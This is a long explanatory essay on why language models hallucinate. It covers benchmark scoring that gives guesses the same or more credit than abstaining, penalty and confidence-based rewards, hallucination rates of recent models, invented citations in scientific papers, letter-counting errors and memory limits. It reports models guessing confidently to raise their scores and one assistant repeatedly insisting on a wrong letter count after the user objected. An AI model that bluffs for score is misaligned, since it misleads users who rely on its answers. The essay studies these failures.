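The newer model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reran the quiz on o4-mini and on the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini. They asked the plain questions first, then told the models to guess when unsure because only correct answers would earn credit. On the plain questions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. When told to guess, it answered 21.8% correctly, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and 76.7% incorrectly. Guessing added almost ten errors for each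 extra correct answer. The two models could probably answer about equally many questions correctly, and their error rates differ mainly because o4-mini guesses more often.

Pretraining leaves a model inclined to guess, as the birthday example showed. Developers can try to correct this during post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models makes that harder.

### Why a guess never scores lower

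Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Let p be the probability that a model's best guess is right. Then

expected score of guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

score of "I don't know" = 0, which is never more than p

When wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, a guess with any chance of being correct scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a guess always exists if one of a finite number of plausible answers is correct. Even if the model has never seen a person's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, so guessing still raises the model's average score.

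The argument applies equally to models that search the web, because guessing still raises the expected score when a search finds nothing. It also holds when developers don't train on the test itself, because they use test scores to choose between versions of a model and between training methods, which favours versions that guess more. If they also use right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning, training itself will favour guessing over abstaining.

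### Making errors cost something

The obvious alternative is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering pays, on average, if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p). The −pt on each side cancels, which leaves p > t. A model therefore scores highest by answering only when its chance of being right is greater than t.

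| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds. The 2026 paper has the correct value, 3.

In the 2025 SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes o4-mini once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. At a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0 and beat both, so a penalized score has to be read alongside accuracy.

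India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose that AI researchers state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would, and add penalties to the main benchmarks instead of confining them to special tests for hallucination. Their 2026 paper calls a question with stated scoring an "open rubric". Its experiments use an equivalent scheme that is easier to explain, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. If abstaining earns 0.75, for instance, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

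### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that collect existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
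| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many subjects | None |
| IFEval | Following explicit writing instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Partial |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks with fixed answers | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning, multiple choice | None |
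| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | None |

WildBench, the one exception, may still favour guessing. It uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Language models also grade some of the other tests and sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing even more.

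Ten tests are a small sample, and the problem is less serious for some of them than the table suggests. SWE-bench runs each repair against software tests, and a programmer can do the same, so a failed guess is easier to catch than an invented birthday. HELM contains hundreds of tests beyond its featured leaderboard. One of them, BBQ, measures social bias with questions whose correct answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. But developers tend to publicise the prominent tests, and Google and OpenAI have both reported results on several of the ten.

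Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. This doesn't measure hallucination either. If a model states 0% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and at its maximum when they are all right.

### Rewarding abstention and stated confidence

The same arithmetic applies to training. If reinforcement learning gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −3 for an error, the best policy is to answer only when confidence is above 75%. With a fixed penalty, the model learns only one threshold, so a developer who wants it to adapt can vary the penalty between questions and state it each time. Kalai and colleagues call the desired result behavioural calibration, meaning that the model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and otherwise declines.

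Another approach is to have the model answer every question and say how confident it is. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues (2025), as an example of work on training models to reason about their uncertainty. A standard tool for rewarding honest confidence is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the reward is c − (q − c)². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

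p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. If it guesses an unknown birthday and claims to be certain, its expected reward is about −0.99, compared with just above zero if it states a confidence of 1/365.

With such a reward, the model answers every question. If it gives a date but says the date is probably wrong, that isn't a hallucination in the sense used here, because the model doesn't present the date as true. But a user may ignore the warning. Kalai and colleagues also note that a sentence such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" sounds unnatural, and that it's often better to leave the date out.

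How many correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well it chooses the questions it declines. Kalai and colleagues measured this in February 2026 with a consistency check that needs no additional training. Each model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and declines if they don't. The table shows the percentages before and after adding the check. The wrong and unanswered shares are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1, so rounding may put them off by a point.

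| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check avoided between two and four errors for each correct answer it lost. A penalty of a little over half a point per error would make the check worthwhile for all four models. Under plain accuracy, the check lowers all four scores. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

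When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the check improved the scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. But at zero they changed the method so that when its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of declining to answer. The gain at zero therefore comes from a second attempt and is not evidence that abstaining helps.

Without the check, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error therefore doesn't solve the problem on its own. The model also needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be right.

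### Error rates of current models

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy and a separate "hallucination rate". *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that this rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. For the SimpleQA results at the start of this section, the rate would be 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, although they answered 75% and 26% of all questions wrongly.

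*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the newest figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 series, a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by four points, so the improvement didn't come from declining questions that the older model would have got right. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower figure for a Google model that was still unreleased in November. The figures for Anthropic's Claude models come from arrowtsx.dev, a personal blog that quotes the benchmark's results.

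| Model | Wrong answer, as a share of questions missed | Declined | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.2% | 95.8% | Voss, November 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28% | 72% | arrowtsx.dev, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 64% | arrowtsx.dev, June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | 52% | arrowtsx.dev, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 49% | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 14% | arrowtsx.dev, June 2026 |
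| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 8% | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 6% | arrowtsx.dev, June 2026 |

The Gemini figure comes from version 1.1 of the test, so it may not be strictly comparable with the others. Voss describes it as how often the model hallucinates, but if the rate has its usual meaning, the model makes errors less often than that. Voss ranks the model among those that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. If it answered exactly 45% correctly, it would be wrong on about 2% of all questions and leave about 53% unanswered.

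A low hallucination rate can reflect a readiness to decline more than wide knowledge. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested this readiness by giving 57 models 200 invented names of microbe species and explicitly allowing them to answer "NA". A model that always answered "NA" would have got a perfect score. The models still described the invented species in 33.6% of cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano did best and another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did worst, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

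### Invented citations in scientific papers

A request for references is also a test on which a blank looks like failure. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experiments between 2023 and 2025 found that models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the citations they produced. To find out how many invented citations end up in papers, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles.

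They looked up each title in two large databases, removed references to non-academic sources, and searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. A missing title doesn't prove that a model invented it, since the reference may contain a mistake or point to an obscure journal. They therefore used the share of untraceable references from before language models were widely used as a baseline, and counted only the excess above it. They call this estimated excess "hallucinated citations", but the method can't identify which individual references a model made up.

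The excess rose steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 it had reached 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 1.91% in SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate an excess of 146,932 references for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The percentages are far lower than in the experiments, presumably because people still choose most references themselves and catch some of the false ones.

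The link to language models is indirect but fairly strong. Within arXiv, fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more untraceable references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same holds for individual papers. Most affected papers contain only a few such references among many real ones. This pattern is more consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking all of them than with a small group producing wholly fabricated papers.

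Existing checks catch only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the journal versions. Their count excludes real papers cited for claims those papers don't make, an error that is harder to detect and that they believe is more common.

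Rarity probably doesn't explain most of these invented citations, just as it probably doesn't explain the errors about Kalai's dissertation title. The pressure to answer helps explain why a model that has stored titles poorly supplies a reference anyway. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten commercial models, found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for them. It concludes that inventing citations is "an induced, not intrinsic, phenomenon". That goes a little too far, because a request for references explains why a model cites something but not why the cited work doesn't exist. The audit also found that agreement among three or more models on a citation raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, though this kind of filter probably favours well-known papers.

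An invented reference can also become a reproduced falsehood if a later model learns it from its training data and repeats it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works that Google Scholar lists because other papers cite them. Such titles in the training data aren't data poisoning, because nobody put them there to change a model.

### Would different scoring change the models?

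One objection is that a model that often declines to answer is less useful. gpt-5-thinking-mini left half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and the consistency check made Grok 4 decline 49% of the questions, including some it would have got right. Whether declining is better than guessing depends on how much harm an error would do. Voss describes two American lawyers whom a court fined more than $110,000 for filing briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. They would have been much better off with an answer of "I don't know". Someone who wants ideas for where to start looking may prefer a guess, as long as the model labels it as one.

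Stated thresholds would let one model serve both, but in practice few people will state one. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a threshold are closer to real use. A model might also learn to be careful only when a question mentions penalties, and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Developers would still have to choose how cautious a model should be by default, because the penalty formula doesn't determine that.

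New scoring also might not change what developers train for. Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows that stated penalties change which of two systems scores higher, but not that a developer would then build a different model. Companies also want to please customers, who notice a refusal immediately but may never notice an error.

OpenAI's record supports both sides. Its researchers published the argument against rewarding guesses in September 2025, yet when GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, they still gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining 86% and 92% of the time, respectively. GPT-6 Astra then cut that rate to 51% while most prominent tests still gave no credit for abstaining, so a developer can evidently make progress without a general reform. But GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on several other tests, and both models score 61 in the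 Artificial Analysis index of overall ability. A buyer who compared only that score would have no reason to prefer the model that guesses less.

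## Counting letters: a model that cannot represent the task

Language models can give wrong answers even when the question contains everything needed to answer it. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and told it to give just the number if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word, checked each letter and counted correctly.

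A missing fact can't explain these errors, because the word is in the question. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to a "poor model". Calling this underfitting is an interpretation. The label partly fits, because there is a rule to learn and a better model follows it. But underfitting also implies a high error rate on the training data, which the DEEPSEEK test didn't measure. DeepSeek-V3 fits most text very well, so the label can apply only to this kind of task.

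### How tokens hide letters

DeepSeek-V3 turns each of the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embedding for EEP isn't built from the letters E, E and P, so the model has to learn indirectly which letters the token contains, for instance from text that spells words out. To count the Ds in one step, the model must have learned that the first token contains one D and the other three contain none, and must add up these counts internally before it produces a number. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that a single token with unknown contents is enough to make the total wrong.

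Writing the word as D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K gives each letter its own token. The model then uses those tokens to compute the next one, so it can deal with one letter at a time and write down a running total. Models can usually spell words out easily. In *EXECUTE* (2025), Edman, Schmid and Fraser found that Meta's Llama 3.3 spelled English words correctly 99.5% of the time. But it was right only 75.7% of the time about whether a word contained a given letter, and 13.5% of the time when asked to insert a new letter after every occurrence of another.

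Tokens obscure a word's letters, but some information about them survives. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to read letters from the internal activations of 16 open-weight models. Even when the prompt asked nothing about spelling, the classifiers could recover a word's first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than clues such as word length would allow. About 70% of this information was already in the embeddings. When the prompt asked about the letters, a second signal appeared in the later layers, and it was stronger in larger models. The researchers don't know what produces that signal. A classifier's success also doesn't prove that the model uses the same information when it answers.

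### The lowest error a family of models can reach

Kalai and colleagues extend their general bound, which links false output to mistakes in judging validity, to models that judge badly however long they train. The language model again serves as a judge, which now accepts an answer r to a question c if its probability, p̂(r | c), is above some threshold t between 0 and 1. Let G be the set of all judges one can make from a family of models by varying their parameters and the threshold. The lowest error rate in the set is

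opt(G) = min over g in G of Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

Here x is a question with a proposed answer, drawn by the coin-toss test from the birthday proof, and f(x) is the right verdict. Training can only choose among the judges in G, so every model in the family satisfies

err ≥ 2·opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

where |V_c| and |E_c| are the numbers of valid and false answers to question c. If each question has one right and one wrong answer, the middle term is 1 and the bound is useless, because opt(G) is never more than one half. (A judge that rejects everything is right half the time.) Kalai and colleagues therefore prove another bound for questions with exactly one valid answer, where "I don't know" isn't an option:

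err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

C is the smallest number of possible answers to any question. To see where the bound comes from, suppose every question has C possible answers, and pick the threshold t at random between 0 and 1. The judge then accepts each answer with exactly the probability that the model gives it. On heads, the test presents the right answer, and the judge wrongly rejects it with an average probability of err. On tails, the test presents one of the C − 1 wrong answers at random. The model's probabilities for these add up to err on average, so the judge wrongly accepts with a probability of err/(C − 1). The expected share of wrong verdicts is

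½·err + ½·err/(C − 1) = err·C/(2(C − 1))

At least one threshold does as well as this average, so opt(G) can't be larger, and rearranging gives the bound. For example, if a letter count can be anything from 0 to 8, C is 9, and a family whose best judge gets 20% of verdicts wrong must answer at least 35.6% of the questions wrongly. The bound has no δ term, so bad calibration can't lower it.

Calculating opt(G) for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 is impractical, so Kalai and colleagues use a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Such models were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. They give it two equally likely prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with "her mind" and "his mind" as the possible endings.

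Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability, q, after each. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He", so its average error rate is one half whatever q is. Any judge made from this model must also give "her mind" the same verdict after both prompts, which is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of "his mind", so half of all verdicts are wrong and opt(G) is one half. With C = 2, the lower bound on the error rate is therefore also one half.

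The wrong pronoun is a grammatical error rather than a hallucination, but it is a clear case of underfitting. Even if both complete sentences appeared in the training data a million times each, the model would still choose the wrong pronoun half the time.

### Two ways for a model to be poor

The trigram model fails because no setting of its parameters can represent the rule. Kalai and colleagues also count a model as poor if its family could represent the rule but training hasn't found a good fit. A model that used the previous eight words would have "She" or "He" in its context and could choose the right pronoun. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^32 eight-word contexts, compared with 100 million two-word ones, so most eight-word contexts would never appear in training. This larger model has a lower opt(G), yet it may still make many errors.

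DeepSeek-V3's trouble with letters is probably closer to this second kind. Its vocabulary is finite and each token has a fixed spelling, so a large enough network could store each token's letter counts. The model also counts correctly more often than the DEEPSEEK test suggests. In *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), which draws on 175,000 strings from real text, DeepSeek-V3 gave the right letter count for 74.5% of questions, compared with 89.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

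Further training can remove much of the error without changing the tokens. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) started from Olmo 3, an open model that scored 56.9% on CUTE, a test of spelling and letter manipulation. After more training on data that included exercises of this type, the model scored 72.9%. A version that they also converted to read bytes, the units in which computers store characters, scored 78.6%. Training accounts for 16 of the roughly 22 points gained.

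Bolmo may understate the effect of tokens, because most of its layers process bytes in groups that resemble words. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) compared small models trained from scratch on the same text. After focused practice with 500 examples of each CUTE task, a model that handled single bytes throughout scored 97.5%, and one that used ordinary tokens scored 46.4%. When the exercises made up only 1% of the additional training data, the scores were 55.8% and 33.1%. Tokens made the tasks much harder to learn, but the token model might still catch up with more practice. The token model also ran 3.6 times as fast as the byte model, which helps explain why developers continue to use tokens.

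### Are the questions just unfamiliar?

Models also make mistakes when a prompt differs greatly from their training data, which is called distribution shift. Few people write down how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, so the training data may contain few such questions. Kalai and colleagues accept that this could contribute, but think a poor model is the more likely cause because reasoning models count correctly. That argument is suggestive at best, since reasoning models may also have been trained more on such tasks.

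Better evidence comes from comparing common and rare words. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count each letter in each of 10,000 words. The best, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most models failed on more than half. Counting errors rose mainly with the number of repeated letters in a word. They had almost no correlation with how common the word was, unlike errors about birthdays, which the theory links to rarity.

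Edman and colleagues replaced the Latin letters in English text with Amharic characters, a cipher that Llama 3.3 had presumably never been trained on. The tokenisers have so few entries for Amharic that they split most characters into several tokens, and no token covers more than one character. In another version, the text stayed in the Latin alphabet but the model had to process it byte by byte.

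| Task (percentage correct) | Ordinary English | English read byte by byte | English in Amharic characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 99.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Find whether a word contains a character | 75.7 | 82.8 | 98.6 |
| Insert a character | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |
| Swap two characters | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 |

The tasks were equally unusual in all three versions, so unfamiliar questions can't explain why the model did so much better with the cipher. Tokens aren't the whole explanation either, because reading ordinary English byte by byte helped much less. Edman and colleagues think that models are biased towards producing real words, and that the cipher removes this bias. Llama 3.3 had also rarely seen English in single bytes, and changing the tokens after training tests a model on a form of text it never learned to use. The same problem may explain why *LLM The Genius Paradox*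 (2024) found that feeding models single-character tokens didn't help them perceive the letters in a word.

Tests with random strings support the same conclusion as the cipher. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Larni, Nahed and colleagues gave eight open-weight models English words and random strings of matching lengths. Random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a statistically significant difference. They also split into shorter tokens, about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English.

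Uzan and Pinter's results limit how far tokenization can explain letter-counting errors. In their counting questions, the number of tokens in a word had little effect, but models were more likely to make errors when the word was longer or the letter appeared more often. Token length mattered more when models had to find a letter's position. Models therefore have difficulty keeping count as well as identifying the letters hidden inside tokens.

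### Where current models still miscount

Larger models now handle many short tasks well. Larni and colleagues asked three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 for the number of characters in a string, after showing them four examples. Accuracy was 69.8% for the version with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. But when they asked for the text between two numbered positions in a document of several hundred words, the best of the eight models they tested was right only 6.75% of the time.

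Success on a famous example may not carry over to similar words. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could finally count the Rs in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that one user then asked about "cranberry", which also has three, and ChatGPT answered one. The reporter asked GPT-5.5 the same question and got the answer two.

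Writing out the letters doesn't guarantee a correct count either. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but kept giving the number of Es as three instead of four. The letters were available, but the model didn't base its answer on them. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and hadn't passed the question to a stronger one. Extra reasoning can even lower accuracy. In Larni and colleagues' test of recognising palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without its reasoning mode and 88.6% with it.

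Long counts remain difficult even when tokenization does not obscure the items being counted. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than 100 model variants to count repeated symbols separated by marks such as commas. Every model was reliable up to some length and then failed abruptly. Google's Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items, then answered 60, and later 100, for a range of different lengths. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens for little or no gain. Spelling out an eight-letter word before counting its letters works partly because the count is short.

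### Remedies when a rule exists

A letter count can be worked out from the question itself, unlike an unrecorded birthday. If DeepSeek-V3 abstained, it would not wrongly state that DEEPSEEK has three Ds, but the user would still not have the answer. A consistency check might catch this error, because the model's answers varied between 2 and 3. The same check would miss the errors of the small Gemma and Qwen models in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), because those models nearly always answered "1" regardless of the word.

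Developers can remove the error by giving the model more practice with letters, using a model that reads smaller units, having it write out its steps, or giving it a tool. More ordinary text is less promising, and regularisation would make little sense for a model that already fits the rule too loosely. For exact counts, a tool is most dependable. Uzan and Pinter suggest a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run a short program. The Python instruction "DEEPSEEK".count("D") returns 1 every time, and the same instruction works on a text of a million letters.

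The system still has to detect when it needs help. ChatGPT's voice mode could have handed the "seventeen" question to a more powerful model, but it didn't, even after the user objected several times.

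## Synthetic biographies: facts seen in training but not retained

Unlike a letter count, a person's birthplace is something a model has to store or look up. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, list three possible reasons a model gets such a fact wrong: it never saw the fact, it saw the fact but didn't memorise it, or it memorised a falsehood from its data. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they usually can't tell which reason applies. Some researchers therefore train small models on facts they have invented or selected.

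### Training on invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) invented 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. A program drew every attribute at random, so knowing a person's employer did not help predict their university. Some people were assigned 31 February, which does not exist, as their date of birth.

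The researchers had 25 sentence patterns for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing. Each biography contained one sentence per attribute, in random order. The model had never seen the test wordings used for that person, so it couldn't score well by reciting text.

The main model had 44 million parameters and saw about two million biographies, or roughly 32 per person. The researchers compared its cross-entropy loss on the attributes with a baseline, the loss from predicting each value according to how common it is overall, without any information about the individual. For 200 equally likely universities, the baseline is ln 200, or 5.30. A loss below the baseline means the model has learned something about the person. A loss above it means the model would have done better by treating all universities as equally likely.

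The model quickly learned how common each value was. Its loss then stayed at the baseline for a long time, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Finally, the loss fell below the baseline as the model began to connect names with facts. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three stages with larger models, other training settings and a different architecture.

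The model was changing internally during the plateau. Language models use a mechanism called attention to select which earlier tokens to draw on. The researchers saved a model's attention patterns at several points in training, then trained new models that used these patterns from the start. The models given patterns saved after the plateau had no plateau themselves. The delay therefore seems to come from learning to draw on the person's name when predicting an attribute. Until the model does that, training on its mistakes can't efficiently correct what it has stored about the name.

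Showing the model some people more often than others shortened the plateau but slowed learning about everyone else. Starting with a small group and then moving to the whole population avoided most of this trade-off. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way got 94.9% of attributes right. A model trained on only 83,000 people for the whole run was slightly more accurate on them, but its accuracy over all 128,000 would have been 63.3%.

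### When confident errors begin

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. During the plateau, its loss on them matched the baseline. Soon after the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline, because it had started assigning high probabilities to wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives one of the 200 universities a probability of 90% and divides the other 10% evenly among the rest. If it has no information about the person, its top choice is right once in 200 times and its average loss is 7.56, well above the 5.30 it would get by giving every university the same probability.

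Zucchet and colleagues call this overconfidence "hallucination". If any plausible falsehood counts, the model was already hallucinating during the plateau, when a random choice of university would have been wrong 99.5% of the time. The confidence is new, and it makes false answers harder to filter out. A developer could filter out the earlier guesses by their low probabilities. Filtering may still help after the model has learned some facts, because it remained less confident on average about unseen people than about seen ones.

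Whether this is overfitting depends on the measure. The loss on unseen people rose while the loss on the training data fell, the usual sign of overfitting. But accuracy on unseen people didn't fall, since it had been close to zero all along, and the model did well on new sentences about people it had seen. Regularisation might reduce the excess confidence but, as with birthdays, couldn't supply the missing facts.

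### Adding new people

The researchers then fine-tuned the finished model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. It started to learn about the new people with longer training. The drop in performance on the original people was larger when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover, but didn't prevent the initial drop.

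The model's attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so it was still using the names. Zucchet and colleagues think the new associations corrupted old ones in the layers that store them. A much simpler network without attention behaved the same way when they taught it 8,192 arbitrary pairs and then added more.

Fine-tuning worked better on people the model had already seen, but too rarely to recall reliably. Of the 128,000 people in this test, 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest, which works out to about 89 biographies each, compared with about 11 for each of the others. The model recalled the frequent people reliably but got only about half of the others' attributes right. Further training on the others raised this to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse that training on new people caused.

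The model had enough room for all of these facts, so it probably missed half of them because the rarer people appeared too few times in its training data. The six attributes carry about 59 bits of information per person, or 7.5 million bits for 128,000 people. Guo and Li (2026) found in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that small models can store close to two bits of random data per parameter, so a model with 44 million parameters has room for close to 88 million bits.

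### When memory runs out

Guo and Li's main result is a theorem about models that really are short of storage space. They treat factual recall as membership testing. In their setup, a huge set of plausible statements contains a small number, n, that are true, chosen at random so that no rule can identify them. A system learns which statements are true, stores some information about them, and later has to accept or reject any statement in the set.

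This setting makes the task easier for the system. The data contain no errors or gaps, and any statement outside the list of known facts counts as false, so the system is always right to reject it. Limited memory is the only remaining source of error.

Let f be the share of true facts that the system forgets, meaning that it rejects them, and let a be the share of false statements that it accepts. When true statements are very rare, the least memory the system needs per fact is

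(1 − f) log₂((1 − f)/a) + f log₂(f/(1 − a)) bits

If the system forgets nothing, this is log₂(1/a). The case a = 1/4 can be illustrated with a long list of random sets, each containing a quarter of all the statements. The chance that a given set includes all n true facts is (1/4)ⁿ, so finding one that does means searching about 4ⁿ sets. Storing that set's position in the list takes 2n bits, or two bits per fact. A system that accepts everything in the set accepts every true fact and a quarter of the false statements.

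The table gives the minimum number of bits per fact for several combinations of errors.

| Facts forgotten | Accepting 10% of false statements | Accepting 1% | Accepting 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

A system with 2.3 bits of memory per fact can either forget half of its facts and accept 1% of false statements, or forget none and accept about 20%. Unless the system rejects everything, the memory it needs to accept no false statements grows without limit as the set of possible statements grows.

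The best compromise depends on how one scores errors. Guo and Li apply cross-entropy loss to the system's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. This loss penalises the system extremely heavily for forgetting a fact outright and giving it a probability near zero. They prove that the best use of limited memory is to give every true fact the same high probability, give most false statements a probability of zero, and give the remaining false statements the same probability as the facts. A confidence threshold therefore can't remove those remaining false statements without removing the facts too. With b bits of memory per fact, they make up 2⁻ᵇ of all false statements.

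A system that stores ten bits per fact would misclassify one in 1,024 false statements about birthdays as true. If a person isn't in the data, all 365 dates count as false, and there is about a 30% chance that the system would classify at least one of them as true. It would then assign that date the same confidence as a real birthday.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on tiny models that learned 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as true ones, and the models used memory almost as efficiently as the theorem allows, with an overhead of about 12%. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random numbers or real ISBNs gave a similar result, with an overhead of 14–22%. Pretraining made fine-tuning faster but didn't noticeably reduce the memory the model needed.

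Developers can still limit confident falsehoods under the theorem by choosing a different balance of errors. When Guo and Li gave more weight to recognising true strings, false acceptances rose sharply, and they advise developers to emphasise rejecting false statements during training. Pretraining offers little opportunity for this because ordinary text doesn't come with labelled falsehoods.

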